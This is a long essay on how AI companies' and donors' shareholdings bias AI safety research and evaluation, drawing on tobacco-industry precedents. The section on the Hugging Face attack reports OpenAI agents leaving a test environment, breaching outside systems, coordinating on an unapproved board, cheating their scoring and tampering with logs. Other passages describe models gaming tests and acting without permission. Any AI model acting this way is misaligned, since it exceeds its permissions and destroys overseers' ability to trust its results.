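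Authors affiliated with the tobacco industry wrote 29 of the 39 reviews that concluded passive smoking was harmless. Those 29 were 94% of all the reviews by affiliated authors, according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998). Only 10 of the other 75 reviews, or 13%, reached the same conclusion. The odds of a harmless verdict were 29 to 2 for affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for everyone else, a ratio of about 94. After adjusting for quality, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and Bero put the ratio at 88.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. The BMJ article reported this as "88 times more likely", but odds exaggerate the gap when one group almost always gives the same answer. The percentages differ by a factor of about seven.

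Nothing else that Barnes and Bero measured, including a review's quality, predicted its conclusion. Even a careful reader could not have identified the slanted articles by judging their scholarship, and three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for the research.

The study can't show that the money changed anyone's mind, because the companies may have hired people who already doubted the harm. Either way, readers see more doubt in print than there is among independent scientists. AI safety donors could have the opposite effect simply by funding researchers who are already worried. Nobody appears to have done a comparable count for reviews of AI risk.

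The tobacco companies also shaped original research. In *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, Barnes, Hammond and Glantz (2006) used internal documents to trace the origins of a study that the industry had cited since 1996 against workplace smoking bans. They found that the industry had conducted it to produce data for that argument.

Independent evidence that passive smoking is harmful gained acceptance slowly. In 1998 the International Agency for Research on Cancer published a large study that put the extra risk to exposed non-smokers at 16%, according to a monograph on the website of the National Cancer Institute (2020). Five years later, Davey Smith (2003) still wrote in *Effect of passive smoking on health* that the impact "remains under dispute". In *The Health Effects of Passive Smoking*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2015) reviewed 16 meta-analyses covering 450 studies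 and found a higher risk of eleven diseases or health problems and no significant link with eight others.

### How much a stake should discount a warning

A simple calculation shows why a funder's stake mattered for passive smoking in 1986 but hardly mattered for cigarettes in 1991. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some harm is real, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then a researcher with no stake warns about it. Assume that such researchers would give the warning 90% of the time if the harm were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The warning is nine times as likely if the harm is real, so the listener multiplies the odds by nine. They become 9 to 9, or a 50% chance.

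Now suppose the researcher's funding makes a warning likely whether or not the harm is real. Researchers like this one would give the warning 90% of the time if the harm were real and 60% of the time if it were not, so the warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the harm is real. The odds become 1.5 to 9, and the listener's belief in the harm rises from 10% to only 14%.

| Belief before the warning | After a warning nine times likelier if true | After a warning 1.5 times likelier if true |
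|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 14% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.3% |

Someone who is already 99% sure that something is harmful, as almost every doctor was about cigarettes by 1991, barely changes their estimate after another warning, so they don't need to ask who paid for it. The funder matters a great deal to someone who starts at 10%, because they get most of their opinion from the warning.

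A donor's stake in an AI company can make a warning worthless as evidence, which brings the ratio down to 1 and leaves the listener's estimate at 10%. It does not turn the warning into evidence that the harm is unreal, though critics of AI safety funding often argue as if it did. But a listener whose original 10% came from earlier warnings by people with the same funder should lower that figure too.

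Shared funding also affects how much a second warning should count. Suppose a listener thinks a harm is 10% likely to be real, and each warning is nine times likelier if the harm is real than if it isn't. Two independent warnings would raise the listener's estimate to 90%. If the second group only repeats the first because the same donor pays both, the estimate should stay at the 50% justified by the first warning.

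By the same calculation, a source's stake can make its claim stronger evidence. A company that would lose money by admitting a harm will rarely admit one that isn't real. If it would admit a real harm 30% of the time and an unreal one 1% of the time, its admission raises a listener's estimate that the harm is real from 10% to 77%. For this reason, the Exxon scientists' memos about climate change were strong evidence. All these percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI.

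### AI harms that have already happened

The broadest review of the evidence on AI is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts worked on it, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It came out in February 2026 and covers evidence from before December 2025.

Bengio and colleagues describe harms that are already happening. Criminals use AI to produce material for scams, fraud and blackmail, and people use it to make sexual images of others without consent. These cases are well documented, but nobody has good figures for how common they are. Criminal groups and government-linked hackers also use AI in real attacks, though the evidence for this comes largely from the AI companies' own security analyses. AI systems also invent facts, write faulty code and give misleading advice.

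The evidence is weaker on jobs and on how people think. Overall employment has not changed measurably, though demand for early-career workers seems to be falling in some occupations, such as writing. Early studies suggest that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. Tens of millions of people use "AI companion" apps, and a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness.

None of these findings depends on trusting a donor, so the evidence defence works about as well for them as it did for tobacco. However, they mostly concern harms other than those that Tallinn and Coefficient Giving's AI programme are best known for worrying about. Citing the proven harms of AI to support a rule meant to prevent extinction has the same problem as Bloomberg's campaign against e-cigarettes, because the policy does not follow from the harm.

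The review has some ties to the donors. Its chairman, Yoshua Bengio, also runs LawZero, a non-profit launched in 2025 with money from Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and others. Some of its writers work at organisations that Open Philanthropy has funded, such as Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Reviewers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta commented on drafts. But Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, ran the secretariat. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the best-known sceptics about AI catastrophe, also contributed, which makes it less likely that one side's views decided the contents.

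### What tests of AI models can show

A test measures what a model can do under controlled conditions. A result is evidence of danger only if somebody would use the ability to cause harm, or the model would use it without being asked. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues mention, an AI agent, which can act on a computer with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Both attackers and defenders can use that ability, and Bengio and colleagues are unsure which will benefit more.

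The evidence that AI could help people make biological weapons is mostly that tests have failed to show the models are safe. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much the difficulty of getting materials still stops people who know how to make the weapons. The companies ran most of these tests themselves, and they have mixed motives, since a warning may advertise a model but safeguards cost money and annoy customers.

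Tests can also miss dangers. Models have become more likely to detect when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a good result might only mean that a model behaved well while being observed.

Some of the evidence comes from government testers, who have no shares to protect. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs in a study by Britain's AI Security Institute. That is about 8%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be between 4% and 15%. The rate in ordinary use might be very different.

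Government money isn't always separate from company money, however. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI put about £5.6 million into The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that also has public and philanthropic backers. The AI Security Institute leads the fund. The money goes to outside researchers who study how to make AI behave as intended, so it has no obvious bearing on the institute's tests. If the British government leans either way, it may be towards reassuring people about AI, since its minister's foreword to Bengio's review praised AI for "transforming economies".

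### The attack on Hugging Face

Until 2026, an AI system breaking into other people's computers without instructions was mostly a theoretical worry. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed a total of five cases, by Cross's count, in which their agents had left a test environment and reached an outside organisation's systems.

The most serious known case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire intrusion and had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, that its agents were probably responsible.

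METR and Redwood Research then investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately but used an unapproved message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on their test. They then spent several days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheat, and some tried to tamper with logs.

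The basic facts are well established, because parties with conflicting interests agree on them. Hugging Face had nothing to gain by announcing a security failure, and OpenAI had even less to gain by admitting it had caused one. OpenAI's admission resembles the one in the calculation that raised belief to 77%. The companies still chose what to reveal and when, so the disclosures are weak evidence of how many incidents there have been. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent also hacked an Australian national healthcare database, which came to light in September. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic "could be investigating" tens of thousands of breaches, but gives no source.

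The attack's significance is less certain. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it "a major warning shot". A sceptic can describe it as a badly secured test by a company in a hurry. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and they judged that systems in 2025 lacked the abilities to cause it. The July attack does not meet that definition, because it ended and OpenAI moved to contain the agents. But it makes their judgment from a few months earlier less reassuring, because the agents exchanged thousands of messages before anyone stopped them.

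### Redwood's $36.6 million grant

Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood $36,566,000 in November 2025 to study how to control AI systems and detect when they fake good behaviour, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Four earlier grants totalled $9.42 million, according to Open Philanthropy, so Redwood has received at least $46 million from the same donor. Berger told Smith that this kind of organisation "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

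Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR on site at OpenAI for six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Cotra previously worked at Open Philanthropy. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

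Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Redwood's link to AI shares is less direct, through Moskovitz and Tuna's non-profit. A damaging report on OpenAI might send some of its customers to Anthropic and leave that non-profit with more money to give.

This is a possible bias, but probably a small one. Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents, so an alarming report about agents could hurt it too. OpenAI had good reason to contest an unfair account, and the investigators stated that it had made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those noted in the text. The grant also came mostly, if not entirely, from Facebook money.

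Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, found that people move freely between AI companies, effective altruist charities and the groups that evaluate AI, and that many evaluators depend on the same charities for funding. He objects to this arrangement, and asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, the funder had a name like "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluators called themselves "Cleaner Futures".

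The comparison is only partly fair, because an oil company would presumably pay evaluators to make it look good, whereas Redwood's report embarrassed an AI company. But Bak-Coleman also asks whether the public will trust the evaluators, and good motives don't guarantee that. His chart of connections can't show that any link changed a finding. He also has his own view of the risk, since he refers to "crank claims that AI is poised to destroy humanity".

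OpenAI's limits were probably a bigger problem for the July investigation than the donors' money. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong criticised the company for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. Six days were also too few to find the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would have to find out whether particular training runs taught the agents to misbehave, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. We would learn far more about the risk of catastrophe from those answers than from the attack itself.

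### Forecasts of catastrophe

Researchers have no past AI catastrophes to count, so they ask people to estimate the chance of one. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, debated the risks to humanity for months. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The debate barely narrowed the gap.

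In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Only about 15% of those invited answered, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so. Expertise in building AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on the world.

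Both groups have received Open Philanthropy money. Bak-Coleman lists the Forecasting Research Institute among the organisations funded by effective altruists, and the institute also supplied forecasts of AI capabilities to Bengio and colleagues. It published the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk, which is lower than a donor trying to spread alarm would want, and this is some evidence that the funding did not dictate the result. The funding may still have affected the decision to ask about extinction, since another funder might have paid for a survey on fraud or unemployment.

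In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor, both of Princeton, argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events to learn from and no accepted theory from which to calculate a number. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to spread and gave people time to adapt. They still want governments to prepare for accidents and misuse.

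Their objection to the forecasts would apply even if a government had paid for every survey. Independent funding could make the surveys more trustworthy, but it would not produce the kind of evidence that Doll and Hill had. The 2026 incidents are a better test of their other argument, that people would keep control of AI systems by ordinary means such as security and monitoring. Those means failed in July, but only for some days, and the damage was limited.

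Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can lock in rules that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave people unprotected. A donor can reasonably argue that even a 1% chance of extinction justifies spending a great deal, but that argument depends on the 1% estimate, and the evidence for it is mostly opinion.

### What remains without the shareholders' money

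A strict test of the evidence defence for AI discards every finding that AI companies or donors with AI shares paid for. The table counts Coefficient Giving as a donor with AI shares because of the couple's non-profit.

| Finding | Main producers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images | Governments, academics, victims | Nearly all of it |
| Hackers' use of AI | AI companies, governments | The general picture, with much less detail |
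| The attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR and Redwood | Second-hand accounts by security experts |
| Agents acting without permission in tests | AI companies, Britain's AI Security Institute | The institute's 10 runs out of 122 |
| Help for novices with biological weapons | AI companies | Little public evidence |
| The probability of a catastrophe | Forecasting Research Institute, AI Impacts | Individual experts' opinions, which conflict |

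One of the remaining accounts of the July attack is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed. It concludes that no human directed the attack. It came out a month before METR's report, so it presumably relied on what the two companies had said. The alliance also sells security training, so it has a modest interest in making the threat sound serious.

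The strict test excludes too much, including OpenAI's admission that its agents attacked another company, which is among the best evidence of danger, and the superforecasters' low estimate of catastrophe, which is among the best evidence against panic. A more sensible test would keep findings that went against the funder's interest and discount the rest. It would keep the companies' admissions and the superforecasters' estimate, and give less weight to the higher estimates from donor-funded surveys.

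The same test applies to reassurances about AI. Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang have a much larger financial stake in the claim that AI is safe enough than most safety donors have in alarm, so their assurances deserve at least as much skepticism. Being skeptical of both sides leaves the risk of catastrophe uncertain but does not refute it.

This problem will probably get worse as more of the field's money comes from AI shares. TNW points out that the budget for scrutiny would shrink if those shares fell. The shares may be useful for mission hedging during a boom, but they would probably fall after a serious accident, so donors would have less money for investigators when the public most needed them.

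## Disclosure, sale, separation and outside money as remedies

An accident that made people want more scrutiny of AI would probably also lower the value of AI shares. Donors who hold those shares therefore have a practical reason to make their safety funding less dependent on them, whatever they think of their critics. They can disclose their holdings, sell them, keep them separate from the people who spend the grants, or persuade others to fund the work.

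### Disclosure

Disclosure leaves the donor's stake in place but lets outsiders decide how much to discount what the donor and the grantees tell them. To do that, outsiders need to know what the donor owns as well as what the donor gives.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list relatives, romantic partners, close friends, past employers and financial interests that might overlap with their work, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a response, such as telling the people who approve the grant about the conflict, bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the staff member from the investigation. Staff must report gifts worth more than $50 and may not trade in companies on a restricted list.

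These are sensible rules for a small field in which grant-makers often know the applicants. But most of the disclosure happens inside the organisation, and the published summary does not mention what Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna own. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's 2004 policy had the same gap. Coefficient Giving also discourages staff from joining non-profit boards, but its section on boards doesn't mention companies, and Luke Muehlhauser's seat was at Anthropic. (A company seat would presumably fall under the general duty to report other conflicts.)

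Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, names only its public stocks in its tax filings. Anthropic has been publicly traded since November, so if Good Ventures holds the shares, its filing for 2026 should name them, though foundations can file as late as November of the following year. Large institutional investors must also report their listed shares to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter. These reports let outsiders follow the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's sale of its Johnson & Johnson shares. The couple's unnamed non-profit may have to start filing them in early 2027. The couple could name the organisation and disclose the number of shares sooner.

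Disclosure also needs to appear where readers will see it, and a reader of one article is much more likely to see a note in it than a list of donors on another page. Transformer, a news outlet funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, promises in its *Editorial standards and ethics* to disclose the relationship in any story that reports on a funder or interviews a funder's employee. It also says that funders neither choose nor review its stories.

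Even a prominent warning may not help people enough. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to reveal their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not fully correct for it. Estimating the value of coins is very different from debating AI, but the result is a reason not to assume that disclosure solves the problem.

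AI safety advocates have a worse record than their opponents on disclosure in elections. Leading the Future, which campaigns against candidates who want AI regulation, is a super PAC. It can raise unlimited sums but must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, so voters can look them up. Public First Action, on the other side, is a non-profit that does not have to name its donors publicly. Anthropic announced its $20 million gift, but other donors can stay anonymous. Neither side is fully open, because the founders of Leading the Future also have links to Build American AI, a non-profit that can keep its donors secret. But Public First Action could publish its list voluntarily. Until it does, allies who complain about hidden industry money will invite the reply that Tom Steyer got when he attacked the Kochs' secrecy.

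### Selling the shares

A complete sale removes the stake if the donor keeps no right to later payments. The donor can then campaign for or against any rule without affecting their own wealth.

Selling a stake can prove very expensive in hindsight. Suppose the couple's non-profit had sold its Anthropic shares for $500 million in March 2025, when that was about 0.8% of the company. Even if the proceeds had since grown by half, to $750 million, paying out 5% a year would provide about $38 million in grants. A 0.8% holding would now be worth about $12 billion and could pay out $600 million a year at the same rate, so selling would have cost charities more than half a billion dollars a year.

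In March 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, nobody knew how much its value would rise. Anyone who kept the shares was betting that this valuation was too low. A donor who sells now gives up later gains only if Anthropic does better than whatever the donor buys instead, and Anthropic's shares soon fell below their offer price. A charity that depends on one company also runs a risk that a diversified one avoids, so the expected cost of selling today is much smaller than the gains of the past two years suggest.

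Tax need not be a major obstacle to selling. An American who sells shares at a large profit may owe the federal government 23.8% of the gain, but a private foundation pays only 1.39%. The foundation would owe at most about $167 million on the sale of a $12 billion holding. So it usually makes sense for a donor who intends to give the money away to transfer the shares first and let the foundation sell them.

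Selling also gives up whatever influence the shares carry. Outside investors in Anthropic probably have very little, because the founders share control of 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Rockefellers spent more than ten years proposing shareholder resolutions at Exxon and got almost nothing. Holden Karnofsky's family is a different case because his wife is a founder and shares in the founders' control of Anthropic.

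Some donors want to keep AI shares so that they will have more money if AI progresses quickly. They could reduce the conflict of interest by exchanging shares in one company for shares in many. In the earlier example, a rule requiring every developer to have a licence added $0.8 billion to a $10 billion holding in one large company, because that company took customers from its competitors. A $10 billion holding spread across the whole industry would lose $1 billion instead. Its owner would still benefit from a boom but could not profit from rules that move customers from one AI company to another. However, the owner would have a reason to oppose nearly all regulation, which would not satisfy critics who already think the donors are too soft. Some AI companies also have no public shares, so the holding would only roughly match the industry.

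No major AI safety donor is publicly known to have sold AI shares to remove a conflict of interest, or to have promised to. Google's purchase of DeepMind ended Jaan Tallinn's stake there, and FTX's Anthropic shares went to repay its customers. But Beth Barnes, a prominent AI evaluator who founded METR after working at OpenAI, wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI equity to minimise "real or perceived" conflicts with METR's work. Donors have had fewer opportunities to sell, since Anthropic's shares were private until November. Selling should become easier in 2027, which will weaken that excuse.

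Selling a stake can't undo the help an investor gave when the company was young. It doesn't change friendships either, and a donor who made billions from Anthropic may still think well of the people who run it.

### METR's rules on money

Another remedy is for the recipient to limit whom it accepts money from, while donors keep their holdings. The Sierra Club did this when it stopped taking money from the gas industry. METR has probably done more of this than any other AI safety group.

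METR takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" matter because many wealthy people give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at another charity that they put money or shares into and later recommend grants from. If the rule covered only donations "made by" employees, an Anthropic employee could support METR through such an account without METR appearing to take the employee's money.

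In an earlier post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR has since given up this source of money, which may soon be the largest in the field. It could afford to, having announced $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026.

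But the rule covers employees, not shareholders. METR's list of supporters includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives, and Schmidt Sciences, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. Both men invested in Anthropic's first large funding round. METR also thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that took part in a later round. The list gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much METR relies on these donors. It also includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute, and having such a broad range of supporters makes it easier for METR to do without any one of them.

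David Sacks, the investor and former Trump adviser, attacked METR over ties of this kind after Dario Amodei proposed it as an outside evaluator. According to Infobae, he questioned whether METR was fully independent, given its links to staff and investors connected with Anthropic. Infobae also says there is no evidence that METR follows Anthropic's instructions or that the two have a coordinated plan to capture regulators.

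METR's published policies address the part of the charge about payment. METR says its highest priority is accurate and impartial assessments of companies, and that its reports will disclose any conflict it could not remove. According to Protos, METR also says in its conflict policy that it has never been paid for an assessment that identifies a company.

The policies help less with staff ties to AI companies. Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and some of her staff came from Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack while at Redwood, is now on METR's staff list. Few people outside AI companies know how the companies train their models, so an evaluator that refused to hire from them would be less competent. METR could reduce the problem by keeping new staff off assessments of their former employers for a few years.

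METR also depends on the companies for access to their models. They give it large quantities of free tokens (the units in which they charge for use), which METR uses for engineering as well as testing. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, from the newsletter Inside the Black Box, notes that METR moved away from funding by Open Philanthropy, which gave its predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022, but still tests unreleased models only because the companies allow it. No law would prevent a company that disliked a report from ending its cooperation.

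Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, discloses that it receives money from large AI companies such as Google, as well as from government agencies and grants (Epoch AI's *support us*). SaferAI, which scores companies on their safety practices, has a more awkward arrangement. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn is its main funder, an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and has commented on the rating method, and Anthropic consistently comes first. The newsletter also reports that SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The cuts are good evidence that Tallinn's money hasn't bought high scores, but they are less useful for judging the ranking, because Anthropic could stay first if every company's score fell.

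### What METR has published about Anthropic

SE Gyges titled an essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* The answer depends partly on whether METR will contradict the company in public, and it has. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little chance of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

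METR was less critical of the next report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

In October, after METR's critical February review, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. This is some evidence that evaluators can criticize a company without losing access, though Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had a strong reason to look open that month.

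METR published a second document on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's staff had guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

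That finding is ambiguous evidence of METR's independence. It embarrassed a company whose chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down, but many investors would be pleased to learn that a company's products were improving twice as fast. METR's refusal to accept the staff's much higher guess is better evidence, because a larger number would have impressed buyers more.

The redactions are a bigger problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's main conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to share those conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and to say whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. It published a table of the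 important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions the same day. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced, and he accepted that this made METR's findings harder for outsiders to verify. He said the evidence was commercially sensitive and that publishing it would give others a roadmap for going faster, which would add to the risks that worried METR.

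He may well be right, but Anthropic would have wanted the same cuts if it cared only about its lead over its competitors. In Yandle's terms, the company is both the Baptist and the bootlegger. Because of the secrecy, readers of METR's assessment mostly have to trust METR, which gives them more reason to ask who funds it. Readers of the Exxon memos could judge the evidence without trusting the Rockefellers, who had paid for some of the reporting.

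McCandlish noted that this project began before Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators and is separate from it. The programme's terms seem stricter. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can demand cuts only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a cut went too far. It isn't yet clear whether those categories would have protected the evidence that Anthropic removed in November.

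Even on the better terms, METR can only publish its reviews, not delay a model. Anthropic can disagree with a review and release the model anyway, and only a government could stop a release against a company's wishes.

### Anthropic's criteria and the Accenture contract

In October Anthropic set out four requirements for outside evaluators, which Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists as expertise, independence, deep access and freedom to publish. Anthropic defines independence as having no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it.

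The consulting firm Accenture doesn't fit that description well. In September, Anthropic named it the first embedded evaluator of Anthropic's most advanced models and said that Anthropic would pay for the work directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. She also noted that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

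Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, and said it was paying because neither existed yet. Admitting the conflict is better than pretending there was none, but does not remove it.

The contract may not make Accenture very dependent on Anthropic. Even if all of Anthropic's billion dollars went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of nearly $70 billion. Faculty, the Accenture business working on the evaluations, and the managers responsible for the contract would depend on it much more. Accenture also relies on Claude Code in its own work, so a finding that Claude was unsafe would be inconvenient for Accenture as well as Anthropic.

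Anthropic has three levels of access for evaluators, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Only METR is at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's approval to publish, including SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the company's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, which worries some experts. A company could follow every rule about money and shares and still pick evaluators it expected to be lenient.

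A pool could solve both problems if the people who ran it also assigned the evaluators. An evaluator's income would then depend on the industry's sales, but not on whether one company approved of its last report. A levy of only 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue would raise $65 million a year at August's annualised rate of $65 billion, nearly half METR's recent yearly rate of new commitments.

Accounting offers a partial precedent. American companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron scandal, listed companies have also had to fund a board that inspects the auditors. A similar body could check Accenture's evaluations of Anthropic without replacing Accenture.

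Governments can also provide some of the outside money. METR gets a small part of its income from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. But public money isn't always separate from the donors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that the National Science Foundation's $10.9 million AI safety programme was a partnership with Open Philanthropy. Governments also change their budgets, particularly when an administration prefers companies to regulate themselves.

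### The American Legacy Foundation

In November 1998 the attorneys general of 46 states settled their claims against the largest American cigarette companies, on terms that made the industry pay for tobacco control without letting it decide who got the money. The companies had to fund a new organisation, the American Legacy Foundation, which would discourage young people from smoking. It was to receive $25 million a year for ten years, and about $1.45 billion over five years for public education.

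Philip Morris was one of the companies that paid for the American Legacy Foundation, and it later funded the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The first was created under the 1998 settlement with the states that had sued the company, and state officials took seats on its board. Philip Morris did not choose that foundation's leader or limit its work to products the company sold. That probably explains why health groups accepted the first foundation and rejected the second.

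The foundation used the money for "truth", an advertising campaign that began in 2000 and told teenagers how cigarette companies had deceived people. A 2005 study in the *American Journal of Public Health* attributed about 22% of the fall in smoking among American school students between 1999 and 2002 to the campaign. Cheryl Healton, the foundation's president, co-wrote the study, so even here an independent evaluator would have been better.

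The companies negotiated a settlement term that barred the foundation from using the education money for personal attacks on, or "vilification" of, any person or company. The cigarette maker Lorillard accused the foundation of breaking this rule, and the dispute lasted until the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the foundation in 2006. A smaller organisation might have softened its advertisements to avoid the lawsuit.

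The largest payments also depended on market share. After 2003 the companies had to keep paying $300 million a year for education only if the firms in the settlement held at least 99.05% of the cigarette market. Smaller firms had taken too much of the market by then, so the payments stopped. The foundation would therefore have received more money if the biggest cigarette companies had kept out their competitors. It kept operating on its savings, and in 2015 it became the Truth Initiative, which later defended Bloomberg's campaign against e-cigarettes.

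An AI levy could avoid this mistake by charging every developer above a certain size and not tying payments to particular companies' market share. But the attorneys general had a strong bargaining position because they were suing over an enormous and well-documented harm. No government has comparable claims against AI companies today, so a levy would have to come from legislation, which the companies can lobby against.

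### Article 5.3

Governments can also limit the industry's part in making policy. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005, requires governments to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Under guidelines that the treaty's members adopted in 2008, officials should meet the industry only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public where possible. The guidelines also recommend that governments refuse partnerships with the industry and keep its employees off the committees that set tobacco policy, and that officials declare and give up any direct interest in the industry. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

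The rule has been useful to campaigners because it doesn't require proof of corruption. A government can refuse an offer because it comes from a tobacco company. The guidelines allow this because they are based on the premise that the tobacco industry's interests and public health can't be reconciled.

Few governments would say that about AI, which they want for their hospitals, schools and armies. Officials also know less about AI than the companies do, and strict limits on contact could keep officials ignorant. A rule like this would still allow inspections under its exception for necessary contact, so an inspector from the AI Security Institute could work inside Anthropic.

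The guidelines would be harder to apply to donors, because they cover people who work for the industry or to further its interests. Tallinn is a large shareholder who pays for campaigns that would probably lower the value of his shares, so a government would have to decide whether owning the shares was enough to exclude the groups he funds. The part about officials' own investments is easier to copy. A law could require anyone who writes AI rules, including fellows whose salaries come from outside government, to sell shares in individual AI companies. That would only partly address Tim Stretton's complaint about fellows, because the organisation paying them might still depend on a shareholder's money.

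### What a small advocacy group can do

Most of these remedies require a billionaire or a government to act. A group with five employees can't make Moskovitz sell his shares, and may have few other funders to ask. The founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety platform, asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million and did not get it. In a postmortem that *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes, he described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them".

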